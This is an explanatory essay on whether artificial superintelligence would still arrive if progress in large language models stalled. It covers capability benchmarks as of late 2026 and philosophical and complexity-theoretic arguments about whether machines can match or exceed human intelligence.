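# Whether artificial superintelligence would eventually arrive if today's approaches to AI stalled

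## What exactly is being asked, and how do things stand now?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, at nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists. The companies that come closest, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all build large language models (LLMs). Many people doubt that ASI is near because they expect LLMs to run out of room for improvement. They may be right, but whether ASI would still arrive later by some other method is a separate question.

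Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that ASI would be fatal to humanity, also distinguish whether ASI will arrive from whether LLMs will lead to it. On the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, they call it unclear whether LLMs can get that far, and they think other approaches may succeed soon even if LLMs do not. As of December 2026, LLMs are still improving fast, so a stall is hypothetical. Considering one is still useful because it separates the prospects of ASI from those of one technology.

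### Language models, scaling and paradigms

An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input into an output. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how engineers train one in two stages. In pretraining, the network guesses the missing text in a passage, and a program compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the parameters to improve it. This is repeated trillions of times. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), the model attempts a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths puzzle, and writes out its reasoning. If the answer is right, the program adjusts the parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. Companies also let the finished model think for longer about each question, and give it tools and a memory so that it can work through long tasks as an "agent".

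Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models while the method stays broadly the same. Performance rises along a predictable curve, called a scaling law, as training uses more computing power. Better algorithms get more out of each calculation, which has much the same effect as adding chips, so researchers multiply the two into a single quantity called effective compute. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

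A paradigm is a basic recipe for building AI. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, replaced the earlier paradigm of hand-written rules, and LLMs are a narrower recipe within deep learning. The boundaries between paradigms are a matter of judgement. 80,000 Hours describes the use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, which took off in 2024, as a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues count it as part of the current one and reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or training procedures. They also report that there is a relatively broad consensus that the current paradigm is not enough even for human-level AI, and that researchers are hurrying to add what is missing, such as working memory and learning that continues after training. They call most of these additions "evolutions" of the paradigm.

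How likely a stall looks depends on which additions to LLMs count as a new paradigm. Counting every addition would mean that LLMs have already stalled, perhaps more than once, and a stall would hardly ever be seen if none counted. A sensible middle course is to count a system as an LLM if its core is a network trained first to predict text and then with reward. By this definition, the reasoning models of 2024 and after are LLMs.

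### What would count as superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the lower milestone, an AI about as capable as a typical person at most intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues use nearly this definition, with the median human as the benchmark. Others set a higher bar. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI by comparison with most human experts, though only on tasks people can do on a computer, and its author concludes that Anthropic's newest model is "almost" there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), shows how much forecasts can depend on the definition. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires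 firms to put the machines to work, it was 2116. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions about dates from the same data.

Genewein and colleagues propose an informal test for ASI. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts, roughly equivalent to an entire research field or a large corporation, have only the technology of 2010. Without that restriction, the standard would keep changing as technology improved, and in the extreme case the experts could pass any test by building an ASI and giving it the problem. Systems that excel in only one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do not qualify.

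The philosopher David Chalmers gave looser definitions sixteen years earlier in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he places at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine could count as AI++ whether or not it was conscious.

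Chalmers's scale and the DeepMind test treat the number and speed of systems differently. Chalmers assumes that making a system faster does not, by itself, make it more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues judge a system by what it gets done, and they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, would amount to ASI even if no single copy rose above human level. AGI plus a great deal of cheap computing power might therefore be enough on their test, while Chalmers's scale would require a more intelligent system. The opening definition of ASI, which refers to large groups of experts, follows the DeepMind test. A stall "well short" of ASI therefore has to mean a stall below AGI, or at a level of AGI too expensive to run in large numbers.

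### What a stall would be

People use AI "stalling" or "hitting a wall" to mean quite different events. One is an input slowdown, in which the method still works but developers can no longer increase its inputs as quickly as before. 80,000 Hours expects something like this around 2030. It estimates that another hundredfold increase in training compute beyond the 2028 level would cost trillions of dollars. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced chip-making capacity, so after one more doubling of that share, the supply could grow only as fast as manufacturers build new factories. Gains would still come, but later than people hoped.

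A ceiling is a limit of the method itself. Once a method reached it, adding computing power and data would no longer improve general ability, though scores on some narrow tests might still rise.

Outside events could halt AI progress even if the current method works. Governments might restrict AI after an accident, or a war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips. Such a halt would also hold back rival methods, so it would be a separate obstacle to ASI and provide little evidence about LLMs.

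Strictly, a stall occurs when scaling and refining LLMs stops bringing general gains. A ceiling would cause a stall directly, while an input slowdown would cause one only if it were severe. The plateau is the period after a stall, lasting until some new method brings large gains again.

People who expect a ceiling or a severe slowdown mostly cite data, cost, reliability and learning from experience. High-quality human text may run out within the decade. Reinforcement learning eases that shortage, because a model can generate its own training examples wherever a program can check the answers, but much valuable work has no such check. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, illustrates the difficulty with robots. A robot can learn to walk in simulation because the floor does not react. Hammering a nail is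 much harder to learn that way, because small errors in the simulated forces ruin the technique, and human behaviour is harder still to simulate. Cost matters because each further gain has required spending a multiple of what the last one did. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish a twenty-step task only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). The same arithmetic can support optimism, since at 99 percent per step the figure is 82 percent. Finally, an LLM's parameters stay fixed after training, so it does not learn a job over months as a new employee does.

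Observers have declared a stall too early before. In 2024 many of them thought progress was slowing because ever-larger pretraining runs seemed to bring smaller gains. Reasoning models appeared the same year and brought faster progress than pretraining had.

### The state of AI in December 2026

The clearest evidence that no general stall has begun comes from mathematics. 80,000 Hours reports that in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of the field's most important problems, many of which had been open for decades. The systems that solved one of the Millennium problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, appear to have done the equivalent of about a thousand years of thinking. The research group Epoch AI designed the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test to stay out of reach, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated it in September, little more than a year after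 the tier was released.

The most-watched general measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, according to this curve. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By September the leading models had passed 16 hours, beyond which METR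 considers its tasks too easy to give reliable measurements. The horizon doubled about every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since.

The trend deserves more trust than any single estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal multiples also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily outside that range. Going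 from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's newest measurement dates from 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, examined the skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and growth stayed exponential where a program can check success. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

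Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave October's two leading models an average score of 65 percent against Epoch's standard for human work. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability, and none met the employee standard.

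These results measure AI's current level, which can be low even while it is rising quickly, as the Remote Labor Index shows. Human judges compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with that of the paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best model scored 2.5 percent when the test began in October 2025 and 15.8 percent the following summer. By 10 November 2026 the figure was 41.3 percent, according to the Dutch news report Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af*. The 240 projects had taken people 29 hours on average, and none included conversations with clients or work lasting months.

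The best evidence that AI is progressing more slowly than forecast comes from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is a good reason to push forecast dates back, but it is weaker evidence for a stall, since the length still grew.

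METR also looked directly for obstacles to progress, spending August to October inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research, and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for the next twelve months. It had little confidence in that last conclusion, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR thought most useful. Even if that conclusion is right, it doesn't cover the 2030s. If progress did stall in the next few years, we would still have AI that already does expert work wherever answers are easy to check.

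### "Eventually", and a chain of conditions

The word "eventually" needs a time limit before the question can be debated. The first step of Chalmers's argument is that human-level AI will arrive "before long", which he defined as within centuries. He allowed decades for each later step. In 2010 he guessed that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

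The time horizon matters because small yearly chances add up. Suppose that during a plateau there is a steady 1 percent chance each year that someone finds the method that leads to ASI. The cumulative chance is then about 10 percent after a decade, 63 percent after a century and 95 percent after three centuries. A sceptic who says "not in my lifetime" and an enthusiast who says "almost certainly some day" may therefore agree on the chance in any given year. With no time limit, any steady chance grows towards certainty, so the dispute is over whether the chance would stay steady.

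Three things have to be true for ASI to arrive after a stall. Physics and mathematics must allow a machine that passes the test. People must be able to find a way to build it, with whatever help they get from existing AI. And they must carry the work through. Chalmers uses the word "defeaters" for whatever would prevent this last condition, such as disasters, lack of interest or active prevention. He attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to each premise, so his conclusion leaves their likelihood open. An estimate of whether ASI will actually arrive has to include that likelihood.

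Moderate doubt about each condition adds up to a lot of doubt about whether ASI would arrive. Hypothetically, someone might give a 90 percent chance that ASI is possible, an 80 percent chance that people would find a method if it is, and a 70 percent chance that they would carry the work through if they could. The chance that all three conditions hold would then be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent.

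That multiplication is valid only because each figure already assumes that the earlier conditions hold. People usually estimate each condition on its own and then multiply, which is correct only if the conditions are independent, and here they are not. Suppose the 80 and 70 percent were separate judgements about a world in which ASI is possible. If nobody finds a method only in futures where people have given up trying, the two failures overlap, so both conditions hold with a probability of 70 percent instead of 56, and the total rises to 63 percent. If instead people stop trying only when a promising method provokes a ban, the two failures never occur together, and the total falls to 45 percent.

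A chain can also obscure the fact that there may be several ways to meet a single condition. The middle condition requires only one method to work. If three independent methods each had a 40 percent chance of success, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.6³). But competing methods are rarely independent, and a single missing idea, such as a way to keep learning from experience, could hold up all of them.

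## Does the human brain show that a machine could match human intelligence?

ASI can arrive after a stall only if such a machine is possible, and the best evidence on that comes from the human brain. A brain is a physical object that proves theorems, writes novels and runs companies, so at least one arrangement of matter can do these things. This existence proof does not depend on LLMs, so a stall would not weaken it, but it covers only human-level ability. The case for machines well above that level needs a separate argument about headroom, the distance between human ability and the best that physics and mathematics allow.

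The argument from the brain has five steps, and a sceptic can deny the premise behind any step that is not a conclusion.

1. Human brains produce human-level intelligence. The premise is that brains really do meet the definition of "human level".
2. The brain is a machine, in the sense of a system whose parts interact according to natural laws. The premise is that nothing non-physical in the mind affects what people do.
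3. Therefore a machine with human-level intelligence is possible.
4. People can build such a machine on purpose. The premise is that no obstacle makes it hopelessly hard to design or assemble.
5. Therefore people could build a machine that matches human intelligence.

### What the brain is an example of

Step 1 needs some care, because one brain is not a sufficient example for every milestone. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, makes a similar argument about "superhuman AI", by which it means a set of systems that together match people at virtually every task and far surpass them at some. No single brain matches the best person at every task, so one brain does not prove that such a thing can exist. If each brain could store only enough to master one career, a machine that could take up any career would need much more storage and might cost much more to run. AI Impacts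 therefore takes the whole human population as its example. Together, people can do any task as well as the most proficient person can, and each additional task takes only one worker's labour. AGI only has to match a typical person, so one typical person is a sufficient example for that milestone.

Chalmers supports step 2 by arguing that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine in this sense. The main way to deny this is to accept a strong form of dualism, in which a non-physical mind steers the physical brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this kind. Even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think that a machine could not reproduce its role. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

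A different objection is that a machine could act like a person but would not understand anything. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and using a rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. To people outside, the room seems fluent, but the man understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Whether or not he was right, his argument does not show that ASI is impossible, because ASI is defined only by what a machine can do.

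### The gap between possible and buildable

Most of the serious disagreement is about step 4, since people cannot make everything that is possible. AI Impacts gives the example of a waterfall whose water moves exactly as the water of Niagara Falls did over the last ten minutes. Such a waterfall is possible, because it has just existed, but people may never be able to reproduce it.

AI Impacts describes two ways a gap like this can arise. The first is that nobody can work out a usable blueprint. The phrase "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" picks out one precise arrangement of water, but a builder couldn't work out from it where any of the drops were. The second is that nobody can carry out the blueprint, either because it requires impossible precision or because tiny errors grow until the water no longer matches the plan. A hash function, which scrambles any input into a short string, illustrates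 the first problem. Computing the string takes an instant, but finding an input that produces a given string can be practically impossible, even when one certainly exists.

AI Impacts thinks that neither difficulty applies to intelligence, though it says little about why. The best reason is that intelligence does not require one exact arrangement. Billions of brains differ in their details and nearly all of them work, so a builder could succeed with any of a huge number of arrangements. Similarly, building a waterfall is easy, and the task becomes hopeless only if the waterfall must exactly match a particular one. People already create brains by having children, although AI Impacts concedes that this does not show they could create any other kind of intelligent system.

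AI Impacts also notes that machines already recognise images and write in human-like language, so it would be somewhat surprising if reaching human level at these tasks took utterly different methods. A stall would weaken this argument, because it would mean that today's methods do not reach human level. The argument would still have some force, since today's LLMs are already far stronger evidence than anyone had in 2022.

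### Copying the brain or repeating evolution

Chalmers offers two arguments that people could cross the gap. In his emulation argument, "AI" means AI of at least human level, and to emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
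3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The third premise is close to true by definition, since anything that behaves roughly like a person counts as AI on a behavioural measure. The second depends on the idea that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, so simulating any machine's physics would reproduce the machine. Nobody would need to understand intelligence first, because a team could copy the brain's parts and connections, switch the copy on and study it afterwards. The argument is especially relevant to a stall because this route to human-level AI does not depend on a new theory of learning or thought.

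The literary theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate within the centuries that Chalmers allowed. Chalmers replied that researchers would more than likely be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for any remaining structure that matters to intelligence, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were not scientific estimates. The argument requires only that emulation be feasible eventually, however practical it looks today.

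Chalmers also makes an evolutionary argument. Evolution produced human-level intelligence through variation and selection, without foresight. If it could do that, people, who can plan ahead, ought to be able to do it too, and much faster. His premise specifies that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to exclude divine help and miraculous luck.

The weakness in this argument is that human intelligence may have evolved by luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who both write about the future of AI, noted that our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Even if it arose on only one planet in a trillion trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had produced them, just as we do, and nobody would exist on the other planets to notice the failures. Evolution's success on Earth would then be weak evidence that engineers could repeat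 it.

One reply is that octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors. We would be here whether or not they had, so the selection effect does not undercut this evidence. Another reply relies on the "self-indication assumption", which some philosophers accept. It treats one's existence as evidence for theories on which there are more observers, so it favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be many more intelligent beings. Chalmers had some sympathy for both replies but gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation. That seems right, because the brain now exists and researchers can examine it, however lucky evolution was.

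### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem that Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier to argue that human minds surpass any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two later books. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules from which a computer could list every provable statement. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system capable of elementary arithmetic, there is a true statement it cannot prove. His example amounts to the sentence "this system cannot prove this statement".

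Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay that argues against the possibility of AGI, sets out the argument for statements of one simple type, such as the claim that a particular computation never stops:

1. Suppose that a program M produces exactly those statements of this type that an ideal human mathematician could prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true statement G of the same type that M never produces.
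3. The mathematician can recognise that M never produces a falsehood, and can see that G must be true if that is so. She therefore accepts G.
4. She now knows a truth that M misses, so M does not capture her ability. Since M could have been any program, no program captures it.

Gödel's theorem guarantees step 2, but step 3 is a problem. The mathematician can prove that if M never errs, then G is true, but a computer can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that M never errs. A program that captured everything she could do in mathematics would be extraordinarily complicated, and she might not be able to check its reliability. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and it is unclear why people would be better able to establish theirs.

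Real mathematicians also make mistakes. Penrose answered that they can find and correct their errors by reflection. That may be true, but being able to correct mistakes doesn't mean they can certify that a particular program makes none. It also isn't obvious that reflection is beyond a machine. A program can add the statement "the system so far is sound" as a new axiom, then do the same for the enlarged system, and so on.

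Even if Lucas and Penrose's argument worked, it would not show that machines can't match human intelligence. Penrose believes that the brain is a physical system that exploits quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, Chalmers replies, engineers could build a machine that exploits the same processes. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord made a related argument, that ordinary computers can never produce anything above their own level in the mathematical hierarchy of computing power. Chalmers answered that intelligence varies enormously within a single level. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein might all be on the same one, so a machine could be far more intelligent than any person without rising above it. AI's mathematical results of 2026 support him, since Lucas and Penrose placed the advantage of human minds in mathematics, and AI achieved those results without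 any ability people may have that computers lack.

### Skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI when it consisted mostly of hand-written rules, based his objection on everyday competence. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that people mostly think without consulting facts and rules. A carpenter reaches for the hammer and adjusts her grip without mentally representing either action. Her bodily skill and sense of what matters let her respond to the whole situation at once.

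The frame problem, which AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, gave this objection some force. A robot that moves a box to another room needs to know that the walls have not changed colour, that the other furniture has not moved, and so on without end. A program that stores its knowledge as explicit statements must either work through an unmanageable number of such facts or risk missing one that matters. People don't seem to face this problem.

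Chalmers replies that Dreyfus was criticising a particular way of building AI. Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules, but he could still allow that it is a mechanical system that works in some other way, such as a network of simple connected units. Neural networks work this way. Nobody writes down the rules a neural network uses to recognise a face, and LLMs acquired much of their common sense without anyone listing facts about walls and boxes. Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. His objection helps explain why that paradigm failed, but it gives little reason to expect every other paradigm to fail.

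The remaining objection concerns the body. Later writers, including the biologist Francisco Varela, held that thinking consists in an organism's continuous interaction with its surroundings. Chalmers replied to critics who made similar points that builders could put the AI in a robot among other intelligent beings, or simulate the body and its surroundings along with the brain. Either would take more resources than simulating a brain alone, but the structure of the argument would stay the same. The objection is therefore more serious for a system trained only on text than for machines in general.

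Against Professional Philosophy argues that computers must also lack self-awareness. Its example is Google's Gemini, which in August 2025 got stuck in loops on problems it could not solve and filled its answers with expressions of despair. The essay claims that Gemini could not say "I don't know" because it was unaware of its own ignorance, but its evidence is the explanation Gemini gave when asked. Even if that explanation were correct, one model's fault would be weak support for a limit on all computers.

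### Modelling a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that anyone could ever engineer a mind. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their case roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
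3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system, roughly, as one whose behaviour depends on much more than its last step or two, and which loses essential information when averaged over space and time. Turbulent flow is one of their simplest examples. They argue that an approximate model won't be enough either, because its predictions will drift away from reality exponentially fast.

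Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who worked at the same university as Smith, thinks the fourth premise conflates the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems well with the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim but mostly support the first. They acknowledge that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but insist that the advance required here would have to exceed the invention of calculus. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out, but the opinions of even eminent physicists are not a proof. The standard example of a proven limit is Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith mention this result but prove nothing comparable about brains.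 The comparison with perpetual motion also fails, because perpetual motion contradicts known laws of physics, while no one has identified a law that AGI contradicts.

Rapaport also questions why a model would have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers are far less reliable than that, yet they manage to drive. Any model leaves things out, and a mind that tried to consider everything would be too overwhelmed to act. People deal with a complex world using incomplete knowledge, so having incomplete models does not by itself prevent a machine from doing the same.

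The book's strongest point is about exponential drift, which means that nobody will build a copy of a particular person's brain and use it to predict what that person will do next month. But a copy does not have to keep matching its original to be intelligent. Two people who start a day in nearly the same state may have done quite different things by evening, and neither is less intelligent as a result. As with Niagara Falls, the difficulty is in reproducing one exact history. Rapaport notes that human-level intelligence is a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it.

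That leaves the premise that emulating the brain is the only way to match human intelligence. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system works in detail, from simulation, which produces the same results by any means. Most AI researchers want only the results. The history of LLMs supports him. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network that would respond appropriately in any conversation. LLMs now converse on almost any subject, and nobody built them by modelling the brain. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, suggests how this is possible. A learned model produces probabilities that it can compute, even when the process that generated its data is harder to compute. It does not have to predict exactly what will happen.

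### A proof that learning is intractable

The most precise objection comes from cognitive science. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some program could behave as people do. But it uses a theorem to argue that no one could find such a program by machine learning, which makes its objection a version of the blueprint problem.

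They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to learn human behaviour from examples. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* bits, with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. The examples come from a source D, and she can draw as many as she has time for. They are free of errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

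Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set that people might show in situation *s*. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is its chance of doing so by guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above that. The margin may shrink as situations grow more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If situations are 100 bits long, the margin is 1/n² and half of all behaviours are appropriate, a success rate of 50.01 percent is enough. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible probability of success.

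The theorem is that no method can do this in a feasible amount of time for every *n*. As situations grow more complex, the resources required become astronomical. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Consider a source that produces strings, each paired with a single bit. Someone guarantees that either a small, fast program predicts the bit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that finding out which is the case is intractable.
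2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it examples from this source, with the strings as situations and the bits as behaviours.
3. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best one beats a coin flip, a perfect program exists. If none does, there is no such program.
4. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible. So no fast learning method exists.

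Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades can be at best a "decoy" that looks human only until someone tests it rigorously.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) located the flaw in the second step. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a source of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any source from which a fast program can draw samples, and it requires the learning method to work for all of them. A method might learn human behaviour very well but fail on Hirahara's strings, and then no contradiction follows. Human behaviour is also far from arbitrary. A chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes people respond to have the regular structure of natural images.

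To show that the argument must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaced "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics still works, yet a neural network learned to classify those images in 2012. The same proof would also make it intractable to learn whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey. The theorem does establish that no method can learn every pattern that a fast program could compute, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

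Worst-case results of this type have a poor record as predictions about AI. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a neural network with just two hidden units and one output. They showed that deciding whether any setting of its parameters will classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of parameters, because the cases they meet are not the hardest ones.

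Guerzhoy sees several barriers to repairing the proof. A repaired version would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to deal with the built-in assumptions that make some methods good at particular problems, such as those that suit image-recognition networks to photographs. One possible repair uses the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers whose output looks like noise to anyone without the key, which would make some human behaviour unlearnable. But people do such things with pen and paper, and a learner that could see the intermediate steps would have an easier task. Hiding the steps would make the problem hard but also unnatural, since nobody needs an AI that can guess the output of a secret code. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, accepted Guerzhoy's rebuttal for publication in 2026. Guerzhoy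 does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that if physical processes on Earth produced human-level intelligence, it is hard to maintain that no physical process could feasibly do so. He allows two ways around this. Either the mathematical assumption behind most intractability results, that P does not equal NP, is false, or something exponentially unlikely happened here and we benefited from it. The second is the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described. A simpler explanation is that producing intelligence was never intractable. However, evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so its success shows that some route to intelligence is feasible without showing that Dr. Ingenia's route is.

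The theorem would also leave out much of what matters for ASI even if its proof were sound. Van Rooij and colleagues count departures from human behaviour as errors, including the kind ASI requires, such as proving a theorem no person could prove.

### How far each objection reaches

To rule out ASI after a stall, an objection would have to apply to all machines. An objection to LLMs alone would be a reason to expect the stall, but it would not show that later methods would fail.

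| Objection | What it would rule out, if sound | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Strong dualism | All machines, unless people can reproduce the non-physical part | Possibly an artificial mind of the same kind |
| Lucas, from Gödel's theorem | All machines | Nothing |
| Penrose, from Gödel's theorem | All ordinary computers | Machines that use the same physics as the brain |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Any machine that people could engineer | Nothing without a revolution in mathematics |
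| Dreyfus | AI built from explicit rules | Neural networks, especially with bodies |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Learning human-like behaviour from examples | Brain emulation and other routes that use different information |
| "Stochastic parrots" and missing world models | LLMs | Other kinds of AI |

The last row covers the objections readers are most likely to have met. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called LLMs "stochastic parrots", machines that stitch together likely sequences of words. Guerzhoy reads this as a comparison with n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding ones. Such a model is indeed limited, because it cannot add two whole numbers of arbitrary length, however large that fixed number is. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued instead that human-level ability requires a model of how the world works, and that LLMs lack one.

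Guerzhoy finds that many of these objections reduce to the same claim when stated precisely. Large neural networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms, including models of the world, so the question is whether an LLM can learn them from a feasible amount of data. If it cannot, LLMs will stall, but that would be a limit on only one way of learning. Children show that there are other ways, since they learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words an LLM reads in training.

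## How much room is there above human ability?

The human brain proves only that human-level intelligence is possible, and ASI also requires room for improvement beyond that level. A few tasks have almost none. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and AI Impacts points out that they choose lunch from a menu about as well as possible, because an ordinary choice gets most of the value. A machine could only do these things faster or more cheaply. But programs now play Go far better than the best people do. AI Impacts thinks many tasks are more like Go, though it knows of no careful accounting of this.

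### What held the brain back

The size of the human brain is limited by the birth canal and by how much a person can eat, but an AI company that wants a larger system can put up a larger building and buy more electricity. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the human brain makes up 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the calories a person burns at rest. In newborns the figure is 65 percent. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons and may need to forage for eight hours a day. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist, believes our ancestors could feed 86 billion neurons only because they learned to cook, which gets more calories out of the same food.

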